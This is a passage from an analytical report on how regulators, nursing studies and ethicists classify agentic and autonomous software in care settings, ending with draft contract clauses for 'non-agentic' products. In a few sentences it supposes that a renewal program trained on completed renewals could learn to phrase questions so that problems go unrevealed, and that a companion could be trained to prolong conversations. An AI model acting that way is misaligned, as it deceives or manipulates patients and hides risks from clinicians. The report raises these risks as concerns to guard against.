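3. **Recommendations:** it is meant to support a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** it is meant to let that professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

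Version A of the fall-risk system only gives a nurse a score, but it probably fails the FDA's exemption criterion on inputs, assuming the agency would treat preventing falls as a medical purpose. The mat under the mattress sends readings all night, and the FDA counts repeated measurements from a sensor system as a pattern. Age, medication and earlier falls are ordinary medical information, so a version without the mat would pass. The agency accepts that a continuum exists between one measurement and a continuous stream. One of its exempt examples uses a lung disease patient's average daily steps, so a nightly count of how often the resident got up might also pass.

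The criterion on inputs is therefore unrelated to agency. A program that labels a photograph of a skin lesion and then stops is a device because it reads an image.

The criterion on recommendations is more relevant here because it concerns who chooses. Version B recommends one measure, such as lowering the bed. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the law as requiring a list of options, so a single recommendation made the product a device. The law firm Covington notes that the agency kept this interpretation in January 2026 but will no longer enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

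Version B would struggle to qualify for this concession because it hides alternatives that scored almost as well, so more than one measure was presumably appropriate. But the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington also observes, so the supplier would be the first to judge what qualifies. A buyer can also ask whether the software shows one option because there is only one or because it has already chosen among several. However, showing a list does not guarantee that the nurse makes the choice, since the radiologists followed ranked lists even when they were wrong.

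The FDA's oversight also depends on how far ahead a program predicts. The agency is prepared to exempt a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains under full oversight. The agency reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under pressure. The same model's fall-risk score might therefore be exempt when it covers the next three months but not when it covers the coming night.

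In 2022 the FDA placed this restriction on time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations. The agency now places it under independent review, which makes more sense because a hurried nurse can receive a recommendation but has no time to check it. Covington notes that the FDA still gives no test for when a decision is time-critical. A care home can judge this for itself by timing how long its staff have to decide.

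Independent review also depends on what the software shows the doctor. Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient. The cancer program is exempt because it shows the full reports, the studies that best match the patient and the reasons for the ranking. The depression program is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies. The two may select treatments by the same method, so their classification depends on whether a doctor can check the result.

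### Software for residents, relatives and care workers

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. The FDA defines them as people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including registered and practical nurses. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, so Version E, the bedside voice, is a device if its purpose is medical.

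This line matters in care, where the person using the software is often not a nurse. A certified nursing assistant may count as a professional, but a care worker without a certificate does not, and neither does a daughter looking after her mother. If a care home buys software meant for nurses and gives it to untrained night staff, the professional whose judgement the exemption depends on is no longer involved.

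The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software, even when the software counts as a device. Covington finds no new policy in the January guidance on products that talk to patients, such as health chatbots and symptom checkers, and expects the agency to address them when it revises another policy.

Version D reschedules the night checks itself, so it directs care and fails the criterion on recommendations. Its supplier could still argue that a rota is administration, since the FDA has treated some tools that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. The most agentic version could then fall outside device rules while version A, with its pressure mat, remained subject to them.

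### Informing, driving and deciding

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from several countries agree on common terms, ranks software by how much its information matters to a decision. Software *informs* clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering action soon. It *drives* clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, such as by predicting a risk. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone or something will act on its output immediately or soon. The framework combines this ranking with the seriousness of the patient's situation to give four categories, of which IV has the greatest potential impact.

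| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A fall score that guides the next precaution would probably count as driving clinical management. If the residents are frail enough for the situation to be critical, the score belongs in category III. That is high for a system with no goals and no means of acting, but it is reasonable because a wrong score can lead to a broken hip. The category reflects how much harm wrong information could do. According to IMDRF, the technology inside the product does not affect it.

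Regulators can also disagree about the facts behind a category. IMDRF and the FDA both describe a program that helps people with diabetes calculate a mealtime insulin dose from their food, blood glucose and expected exercise. In 2014 IMDRF wrote that the condition was not normally time-critical and put the program in category II. The FDA writes that the program supports time-critical decisions. Both views are defensible, because a patient usually has a few minutes to check the calculated dose, but too large a dose can become dangerous within hours.

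A definition for care should borrow IMDRF's rule that a serious situation counts as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. Another of IMDRF's examples shows why the wording of a specification matters. Software for elderly patients reads wearable sensors, detects a racing heart or signs of a chest infection, and notifies "caregivers". IMDRF puts it in category I because it informs in a serious situation. If those caregivers are relatives with no professional to call, IMDRF's own rule would move the software to category II.

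The 2014 framework leaves out software that controls a piece of medical hardware. A later supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), includes it and adds a description of autonomy with four degrees:

- **Non-autonomous:** a user considers the output when making a decision.
- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene.
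- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect by itself in some cases only, as when software clears normal results and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
- **Autonomous:** the output affects the next clinical step without any user intervention.

Version A is non-autonomous. Version C, whose draft takes effect unless a nurse rejects it within an hour, is supervised at best, since it's possible that nobody is watching. IMDRF also recommends recording whether an output goes to a person or to another device, which an inspector can verify by tracing the physical connection or reading the code.

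The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a similar classification with the billing codes that American doctors use. It groups software by how much of a doctor's work the software does. *Assistive* software detects relevant data without analysing it. *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data and gives the doctor a clinically meaningful result. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

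The AMA divides the autonomous class into three levels. At level I, nothing happens until a doctor acts on the software's conclusion. At level II, the software initiates a step but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At level III, the software starts managing the patient, and a doctor who disagrees has to contest it. Care specifications could use this distinction because it establishes what happens when a busy person does nothing. If a nurse ignores version B, the bed stays where it is, but if she ignores version C, the care plan changes.

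### A test without a goal and a pump with a target

Two products for people with diabetes show that autonomy and agency do not always occur together. The first, IDx-DR (later renamed LumineticsCore), tests for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the light-sensitive layer of the eye. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to make this diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

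*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the software's main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The trial compared the software's results with those of a specialist centre that had wider photographs and scans of the retina. The software detected 87.2 per cent of people with more than mild retinopathy (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it (88.3 to 92.7). It could give a result for 96.1 per cent.

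If 200 out of 1,000 patients had the disease, a test with these rates would find about 174 and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 of the 800 others unnecessarily. These are consequential decisions, and no clinician reads the photographs before the patient gets the result.

Yet the software does not steer towards any outcome. It returns the same answer for the same photographs whatever the patient does afterwards, and it receives no information about whether she went to the specialist. Its developer may have set it to refer patients more readily than it clears them. That would be a preference in the broad sense that Bengio and colleagues use for a weighted classifier, but the software takes no further steps to get anyone treated.

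The second product, a closed-loop insulin pump, uses a sensor under the skin to measure glucose every few minutes. A program predicts where the level is heading and increases or reduces the flow of insulin, then uses the next reading to correct the flow again. IMDRF cites glucose readings that automatically control the background dose of insulin as an example of output close to the final intervention in treatment. The pump has a target, acts towards it repeatedly and uses feedback, so it is an agentic system in the ordinary sense.

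Its agency is limited because the patient or doctor sets the target and the program can do little except change the flow. If the tube comes loose, a simple controller may keep raising the dose because the glucose isn't falling. In this respect it resembles a thermostat that also forecasts. A definition that requires adaptation to new circumstances could exclude it, although a hospital would still want to know that it acts all night.

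A designer can change the autonomy of either product without changing what it pursues. If an eye specialist has to confirm every result of the retinopathy test, the test becomes less autonomous but still has no goal. The pump becomes non-autonomous if the patient has to approve every change in the flow, but it still selects each dose to reach the same target. A buyer who accepts "a person confirms each step" as proof that a product is non-agentic would misclassify this pump.

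Prescription renewals are harder to classify. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, whose software handles requests to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. It asks the patient questions, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software would decide routine cases in that class on its own. According to Covington, the FDA's January guidance does not address AI-generated renewals.

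The company's earlier study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent. This is weak evidence about renewals, where the important mistake is continuing a medicine the patient should have stopped or a dose that should have changed. A useful result from the pilot would be how many renewals a doctor would have refused after reviewing the case without seeing the software's decision.

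Unlike the retinopathy test, the renewal software brings about a change, but it needn't follow the patient afterwards as the pump does. Under IMDRF's terms, it becomes conditionally autonomous once the doctors stop reviewing routine cases. Whether it pursues anything beyond answering the request depends on how the company trains and selects it. If it follows a fixed checklist, it has little room to pursue another goal. If the company kept whichever version completed the most renewals, the software could learn to ask questions in a way that makes problems less likely to be revealed.

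### What the nursing studies count as agentic

In health care, "agentic" usually refers to a set of capabilities. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe agentic systems as combining reasoning with planning, memory, tool use and sequential action. They add that prediction, generation and agentic functions can coexist, so a system labelled "predictive AI" on its data sheet may still be an agent.

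The most detailed attempt to apply the word to nursing comes from El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. They identified 847 records, read 91 reports in full and included 28. They disregarded what the developers called their systems and looked for three features in the behaviour that each report described:

1. The system carries out a goal-directed sequence of more than one action.
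2. Information that it obtains while running changes what it does next. A change in the wording of its reply is not enough.
3. Depending on what happens while it runs, it uses an outside tool or source, changes its environment, or hands the case to a person or service.

Two reviewers marked each feature as present, absent or unclear. They marked a feature unclear if the report didn't mention it, so missing documentation did not count as evidence that a system was non-agentic. Thirteen reports had all three features, 11 lacked at least one, and four were indeterminate. Buyers should also treat undocumented features as unclear.

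| Area | Reports | All three | Indeterminate | At least one absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical and operational work | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Education and training | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Patient information | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotics and theoretical simulation | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The developers' labels did not reliably show which systems qualified. One "multi-agent" system for delirium failed because it retrieved evidence for every patient in the same way. A chatbot for people with gastric cancer qualified because it checked each question before deciding whether to search. A system can also qualify without learning or making its own plans. A chatbot about catheter care did so with 30 prepared dialogue paths and a search for questions it could not confidently match to a path. El Arab and colleagues state that fixed rules can satisfy the second feature.

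Only two of the 13 qualifying reports evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients. The first randomly assigned 2,185 outpatients to a nurse alone or to an audio chatbot supported by a nurse. The chatbot spoke to the patient and called for immediate review when it detected uncertainty in its answer. Average satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 without it. With the chatbot, patients had to repeat questions in 3.2 per cent of cases, compared with 14.4 per cent without it, and negative emotions occurred in 2.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent. Ratings of accuracy and safety did not differ significantly.

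The nurse could correct an answer only if the chatbot's alarm flagged it. Researchers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, six of which the alarm had missed, so "a nurse reviews uncertain answers" was true of 85 per cent of these cases. El Arab and colleagues warn that 20 nurses rotated between the two groups every four hours and that the analysis apparently ignored differences between nurses and shifts. The trial did not measure patients' later health or the nurses' total workload.

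The other report covered 1,606 telephone calls to 1,431 patients due to have a medical procedure. The system gave approved instructions, collected answers, redialled when nobody picked up and passed certain concerns to a nurse. It was not allowed to give advice about medicines, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off every call. In the second phase, 24 of 800 calls had a reliability problem. The researchers estimated that preparation took a nurse 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with the 20 minutes nurses reported for usual care. They inferred the 8.9 minutes from when nurses signed reports and had no comparison group working at the same time, so the estimate doesn't establish that nurses had less work.

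Both systems have the same three features, but they differ in autonomy. The outpatient chatbot answers most questions without a nurse, which makes it conditionally autonomous in IMDRF's terms, whereas a nurse checks every telephone call. A specification that recorded only that both systems were agentic would omit this difference.

El Arab and colleagues repeatedly warn that their classification is exploratory and unvalidated, and that it doesn't measure agency, autonomy or safety. The two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion but did not calculate how often they disagreed. Changing one judgement about a simulated robot would reduce the 13 qualifying reports to 12. The figures count publications, some of which share authors and equipment, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of nursing systems is agentic. Across all 28 reports, the reviewers found no evidence establishing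 autonomous nursing practice, lasting benefit to patients or a lower total workload.

Conversation alone does not satisfy the third feature, so the bedside voice lacks it even if it tries one phrase after another until the resident lies down. If the supplier adds a function that calls a nurse when the resident stays sitting up, the voice becomes safer but now has all three features. A buyer who simply preferred products with fewer agentic features would therefore choose the less safe version, which never calls for help.

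### Goals and training in the existing schemes

The table compares how the main schemes treat the retinopathy test and the pump. Some entries are judgements, because the organisations have not classified these exact products in every scheme.

| Scheme | What it measures | Retinopathy test | Closed-loop pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | Whether decision support is exempt from device law | Device | Device |
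| IMDRF, 2014 | Importance of the information and seriousness of the situation | Diagnoses, probably category III | Outside the framework |
| IMDRF, 2025 | Involvement of the user | Autonomous | Supervised or autonomous |
| AMA classes | How much of the doctor's work the software does | Autonomous | Plausibly autonomous, level III |
| Nursing review | Conditional behaviour over several steps | Lacks at least the third feature | Plausibly all three |

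Only the nursing review separates the two products by something like agency, and it uses "goal-directed" to describe a sequence of actions in a published report. The reviewers did not test whether a system still worked towards the same result when circumstances changed, or examine what its training had rewarded.

A deeper limitation of the regulators' schemes is that they start from what the manufacturer intends. All four of the FDA's criteria concern intended functions. IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown in its specifications, instructions and other information. This is a sensible basis for holding a company to its claims, but implicit agency won't appear in the instructions because the developer did not intend it.

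To support independent review, the FDA recommends a plain description of how the developer built and validated the software, including its general method, its data and the results of clinical studies. A doctor can use this description to judge whether the software will be accurate for her patients, but not to tell whether the effects of deployed scores influenced which version the supplier kept.

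IMDRF's 2025 supplement comes close to the issue when it distinguishes software that updates itself from software whose updates the manufacturer or user controls. This distinction is based on who changes the product. A supplier that chose among deployed versions based on their results would still control every update, so its product would fall into the group that appears safer.

Emotional support falls partly outside all these schemes. The device criteria may not apply to a companion that talks to a lonely resident if it has no stated medical purpose. The FDA has a separate policy on low-risk wellness products, which it revised on the same day in January as its decision-support guidance, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. A company might train such a companion to prolong conversations. The resident could then find it harder each evening to stop talking to it, even though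 its label truthfully described it as non-medical software that only talks.

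## Responsibility for systems that are not agents

Suppose a lonely care home resident tells her companion software that she has stopped taking her heart tablets. The software replies kindly, but none of the staff hears about it, and a week later she is in hospital. Her family will ask who should have noticed, whether or not the software had goals. If the supplier proves that the product is non-agentic, that rules out the software itself, but the developer, the manager who bought it and the carer on duty could still be responsible.

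### Making a difference and answering for it

Writers on nursing ethics use "agency" in senses that engineers rarely need. *Cared for But Not Cared About?* (Kimani, 2026) starts by defining agency as the capacity to make a difference to what occurs. A chatbot has functional agency because its replies shape what people think and do. Agency can also be distributed across users, software, designers, the institution that installed the software and the care services around it. Moral agency is a much stronger notion that requires the capacity to recognise moral reasons, form commitments and take on obligations towards another person. A system doesn't acquire that capacity by having large effects.

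Even version A of the fall-risk software, which only gives a score, has functional agency once a nurse acts on the score. The concept is far too broad for a product description because it also covers a printed leaflet. It is a sensible starting point for an investigation, though, because it covers everything that contributed to the harm. Moral agency is too narrow to be useful on a label. A supplier can deny that any rota program has it, but this tells the buyer nothing, since hardly anyone would have claimed it did.

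Kimani also separates responsibility from accountability. Responsibility is the forward-looking obligation to make sure that somebody's need is met. Accountability means that identifiable people have to explain and justify a decision and answer for what they did or left undone. In the heart tablets case, a manager may be accountable because she has to sign the incident report, although the home had never made anyone responsible for finding out what residents tell the companion. Kimani concludes that agency may be spread over many people and machines, but somebody still has to divide up the responsibility and assign the accountability.

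### Why the nurse?

A common view in the profession is that responsibility stays with the clinician. In *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026) define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and answer for their actions. They argue that current AI systems don't qualify because they lack sentience and have no human sense of responsibility when they cause harm. Responsible use of AI in a clinic therefore lies "squarely with the human actor", who in their essay is the nurse.

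Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion about clinicians from the idea that medicine is a public commitment to the good of the sick. A clinician has to judge how general knowledge applies to a particular patient, respond to that patient as a suffering person, and decide what should be done as well as what could be done. In their view, no AI system can bear any of these responsibilities. They add that a clinician also fails in her duty if she refuses, without good reason, to use a tool shown to reduce errors. A nurse can therefore be at fault for following a bad score or for ignoring a good one, and she may have little besides the score itself with which to judge whether it is good.

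Some philosophers loosen the link between moral agency and responsibility. According to Ulrich and colleagues, Daniel Tigard thinks people could treat an AI system as if it were responsible in certain contexts, and could demand that its programmers or users take responsibility even for behaviour they could not have foreseen. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders compare artificial agents to rescue dogs, which do good or bad things because of their training but are not responsible for them. They call this "mindless morality" and count such agents as moral agents. Ulrich and colleagues fear that this approach would eliminate accountability, but it need not, because people can retrain or retire a rescue dog that fails and still ask who was responsible for sending it.

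The argument for holding the nurse responsible also has a gap. If AI is not a moral agent, some person or institution has to answer for the harm, but it doesn't follow that the person using the system does, because the people at the developer and on the purchasing committee are moral agents too.

Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, makes this objection on behalf of nurses, who often have little authority over the design, purchase or installation of the systems whose failures they have to repair. She borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. She cites a study by Elish and Tim Hwang of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, in which the law and the public continued to hold the nearest human accountable even after pilots came to share control with software.

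The company Hippocratic AI already sells one of Kimani's examples, software that telephones patients after they leave hospital, goes through their medicines and asks about new symptoms. A nurse selects the patient, starts the call and reviews the result, while the software conducts the conversation. The company says "the AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician". But the software can also select what to keep from earlier calls and bring up in later ones, so the nurse reviews a conversation that depends on selections she may never have seen. She may also have no time to act on what she finds. If the software made 120 calls in a shift and each review took four minutes, the reviews alone would fill eight hours.

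It seems fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. A nurse who had ten quiet minutes and ignored an obvious error should answer for that. The manager answers for a rota that never leaves ten quiet minutes, and the supplier answers for an error rate it knew about and did not disclose. Omeljančiuk and colleagues come close to this with five requirements for what they call meaningful human control:

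- clinical judgement takes precedence over the system's output
- nobody forces clinicians to follow the automation
- people can trace and explain the outputs
- clinicians and institutions are open with patients about the use of AI
- clinicians keep the authority to decide.

The paper presents these as ways to protect the clinician's role, but most of them are outside a nurse's control. Only her employer can stop forcing her to follow a system, and only the supplier can make the system's outputs traceable.

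### The responsibility gap

The dispute so far has been about which person is responsible, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines there may be nobody. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker can no longer predict its behaviour, and its operator may be even less able to. If responsibility requires control and nobody has enough control over such machines, society must either give them up or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

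This argument depends on learning and unpredictability rather than goals, so it could apply to a predictor that pursues nothing, but not to a thermostat, whose behaviour is perfectly predictable. It is weaker when applied to a product whose weights stay fixed after delivery. Nobody wrote the network's rules, but the supplier can test that version on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes. If the supplier knows that a score for predicting falls misses one in ten, it can't say which fall the score will miss next, but it can still take responsibility for deciding that this error rate was acceptable in a product it sells.

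Sven Nyholm replied to the gap argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), which deals with self-driving cars and military robots. He accepts that such machines have a kind of agency but denies that they act alone. They work with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or alter them, much as a subordinate works under a manager. To find who is responsible, he therefore asks who is in charge of the joint work. If a car's manufacturer keeps monitoring and updating it, the manufacturer may be in charge rather than the person in the driver's seat.

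The reply works at least as well for software without goals, because any goal it serves must be somebody else's. But it assumes that someone is in charge, and in a care home supervision may be divided among a supplier who updates the model, a manager who sets the alarm threshold, and a nurse who watches the screen. Omeljančiuk and colleagues use "responsibility gap" for roughly this situation, where it is unclear whether the clinician or the developer is responsible. This problem differs from Matthias's because there are too many candidates for responsibility instead of none, and people can solve much of it in advance by writing down who does what.

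In two American disputes, software that returned little more than a number came to determine the care people received. Neither dispute depends on showing that the software had goals.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for some disabled people in Arkansas to have help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then adopted a rule based on a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by how much care they are likely to use. The group determines their hours. The system doesn't pursue goals, and it receives no information about what happens to someone whose hours it has cut.

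The change left little for staff to decide. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs said that an algorithm had replaced the nurses' assessments and that their hours of help had fallen by 43 per cent on average. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. A federal order by Judge D. P. Marshall in a related case names two of the people affected, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Arkansas Online reported reductions for many of the 8,800 people on the programme.

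In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. According to Justia's summary of the majority opinion, the court agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win. It did not find that the formula measured need badly. The department later obtained an emergency rule through the legislature, and a lower court held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in April 2019, although a dissenting justice wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the lower court's earlier ruling.

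The advocates who fought the formula say the state stopped using it after 2018. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, their account of the following years, describes a replacement that was technically simpler but still used algorithms. It classified 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal, and the advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

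Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise here, because a public department chose the system and wrote the rule that made its result binding, and the plaintiffs sued that department. Replacing one goalless formula with a simpler one did not protect Arkansas residents either. Under the new formula, many of them had no chance to object while they still had their care, and a buyer who checked only whether the software was an agent would not have asked about that.

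### A predicted length of stay

The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the program compares a patient with similar patients and recommends an estimated amount of post-acute care, meaning care needed after a serious illness or injury. The plaintiffs are patients with Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans, or such patients' estates and families. No public rule made the program's estimate binding, and the parties disagree about whether anything else did.

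They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement and that employees had to follow it or risk dismissal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a claim from the health news site STAT, which had investigated the program. According to STAT, managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. If staff worked to that goal, a doctor's opinion could hardly have changed the length of the stay.

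UnitedHealth disputes this. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied any use of nH Predict. By the time of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), it argued more narrowly that the plaintiffs were wrong to assume that the program makes coverage decisions, and that the company had not used the program before July 2019.

Insurers decide on this kind of care before or during treatment, so a refusal can end care already under way. UnitedHealth eventually refused to cover further care for every plaintiff. Many paid for it themselves and others went without. The complaint alleges that some became sicker or died as a result. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits this,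 that he was having physical therapy in early July, and that his insurance did not pay for the services he received after the refusal. It denies most of the remaining allegations or says the company can't confirm them.

The plaintiffs say that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed when patients appeal, which UnitedHealth denies. Even if correct, the figure covers only refusals that were appealed. If 20 out of 1,000 patients appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90 per cent, but nobody has checked the other 980 refusals. The court also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else that changed when naviHealth took over the work.

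In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which rest on a statement in the insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and on whether signing a refusal under pressure to match a number counts as making one. The judge had to assume for this ruling that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

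The March 2026 order left that question for later but settled what evidence the plaintiffs may see. UnitedHealth must produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records of how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, and of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. It does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. This division is reasonable because the same code could produce a helpful estimate in one company and a fixed limit in another, and the difference would show in how each company treats employees who depart from the program's output.

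UnitedHealth told the court that identifying everyone involved in issuing the notices that end coverage would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. Kimani's distinction is useful here because agency was spread over thousands of people and a program, and blaming each coordinator for a share of a refusal would be slow and mostly unfair. The contract makes the insurer answerable for the whole arrangement, whatever the program turns out to have done.

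No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026.

### Comfort that nobody answers for

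A fall score or a predicted length of stay affects people through someone else's decision, whereas companion software affects them directly, often in ways they welcome. Kimani calls the comfort such a system produces "engineered comfort", and the practice of designing systems to produce it "engineered care". She treats the comfort as real, but she is concerned that a system can produce it without anyone having taken responsibility for the person who receives it.

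Kimani's example is a university student who feels overwhelmed at midnight and opens the university's mental health chatbot. It answers with sympathy, and the student feels heard and calms down enough to sleep. Kimani compares this with political theorist Joan Tronto's four elements of good care: noticing a need, taking on the obligation to meet it, meeting it competently, and staying answerable as the person's situation changes. The chatbot appears to notice, and the student's relief suggests that something worked. But nobody has judged how serious the distress is or whether it is getting worse, or taken on the obligation to find out.

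Kimani asks who, if anyone, has assumed responsibility for a particular person's needs. A relative or an inspector can check the answer without settling whether a language model has beliefs, goals or an inner life. Critics often argue that a chatbot's empathy is empty because the machine feels nothing, but Kimani avoids relying on that argument because nobody can directly inspect a nurse's feelings either.

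Good results can make the problem harder to see. Kimani cites a randomised trial by Yahagi and colleagues of 100 surgical patients, in which those who consulted ChatGPT before their operation reported less anxiety and clearer information than those who consulted a nurse. A hospital that measured only anxiety and clarity might conclude that it no longer needed the nurse. Her other paper describes a robot that calms an agitated person with dementia using sounds and movement. If pain had caused the agitation, the robot could remove the only sign of it that staff would have noticed. Version E, the bedside voice in the fall-risk example, could do the same to a resident who sat up because she needed the toilet, and the data from the mat would show a success.

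A good counterargument is that an attentive nurse may be the wrong comparison, because the student at midnight would probably have had nobody to talk to until morning. The World Health Organization puts the global shortage of nurses at 5.8 million. Some people also find a machine easier to confide in because it doesn't get tired or need anything back. Kimani draws on Zhan's study of a Chinese migrant woman who sought help in both China and Britain. Zhan describes AI listening as a "care-patch", a provisional measure that becomes valuable where human listening is scarce, slow to arrive or felt as a burden. Kimani also concedes that insisting on a caring relationship might put an ideal ahead of people's well-being, and that teams in ordinary hospitals already share responsibility.

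Kimani answers that she objects to substitution, not to the patch. An institution goes wrong when it counts the comfort as the care it owed, for example by buying a chatbot because of its satisfaction scores without providing a reliable route to a professional. This seems right, and it means scarcity is a much better argument for the student than for the university. The student can't hire a counsellor for the night, but the university may be able to, and a cheap chatbot that keeps complaints down gives it less reason to. Kimani's paper is conceptual and has no data on whether institutions do respond this way. Someone could study this by recording counsellors' hours and referrals for a few years before and after universities introduce a chatbot.

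Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, warns of "care-washing", in which companies describe products in the language of well-being and dignity while the products mainly serve the company. She also expects that people who accept that technology can care will gradually ask less of care. Her warning applies to two labels a supplier might put on a companion, "caring" and "non-agentic". The first describes an effect the supplier hopes for and the second describes the software, but a buyer can read both without learning whether anyone will act if the resident mentions her tablets.

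### Two laws on therapy chatbots

Some lawmakers have placed duties on companies without first asking whether the software is an agent. Kimani describes two American state laws from 2025. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows AI to provide psychotherapy only if a licensed professional is in charge of it, and she reports that harmful chatbot conversations prompted the law. California's Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI systems from implying a connection with licensed health professionals when no such professional genuinely oversees them.

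As Kimani describes them, both laws depend on the service the company offers or the impression it gives. A company whose chatbot conducts psychotherapy in Illinois could not defend itself by proving that the model only returns text, keeps no memory and has no goals. The Illinois law also partly answers Kimani's question about responsibility, because it requires a licensed person to be in charge of the therapy.

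An AI companion for lonely residents may fall outside both laws if it offers conversation instead of therapy and never suggests that a nurse or psychologist is involved. Its supplier may then comply with both even if nobody follows up what residents tell it. In the case of the heart tablets, the resident's safety would depend on whether the care home had given a named member of staff the job of following up, and enough time to do it.

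## Writing the definition for a care setting

In a care setting, "non-agentic" has to mean both that the product changes nothing in anyone's care until a person decides on the change, and that nobody designed or trained it to choose outputs based on what they will get people to do. An inspector can check most of the first claim by examining the product, but has to rely mainly on the supplier's records for the second. The ten clauses below put both claims into contract wording. They are a proposal that no regulator has adopted or tested as a set.

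A product is non-agentic for a stated use if all of these hold:

1. **Purpose and unit.** The label covers the whole product, in one numbered version with its delivered settings, for one stated use.
2. **Outputs and recipients.** The product returns only the outputs on a written list, only to the people on that list, and has no permission to change anything.
3. **Start.** A listed person starts each run. A sensor may start only an alarm or a message that staff wrote in advance.
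4. **Silence.** If nobody responds to an output, care stays as it was, although an alarm may pass to a deputy.
5. **Review.** Whoever decides has the time, information and authority to reject a wrong output, and a test with planted errors confirms it.
6. **Memory.** The product keeps nothing from one use to the next except listed items that staff can read and delete.
7. **Contact.** The product does not compose or choose what it says to a resident who depends on it or cannot weigh its words.
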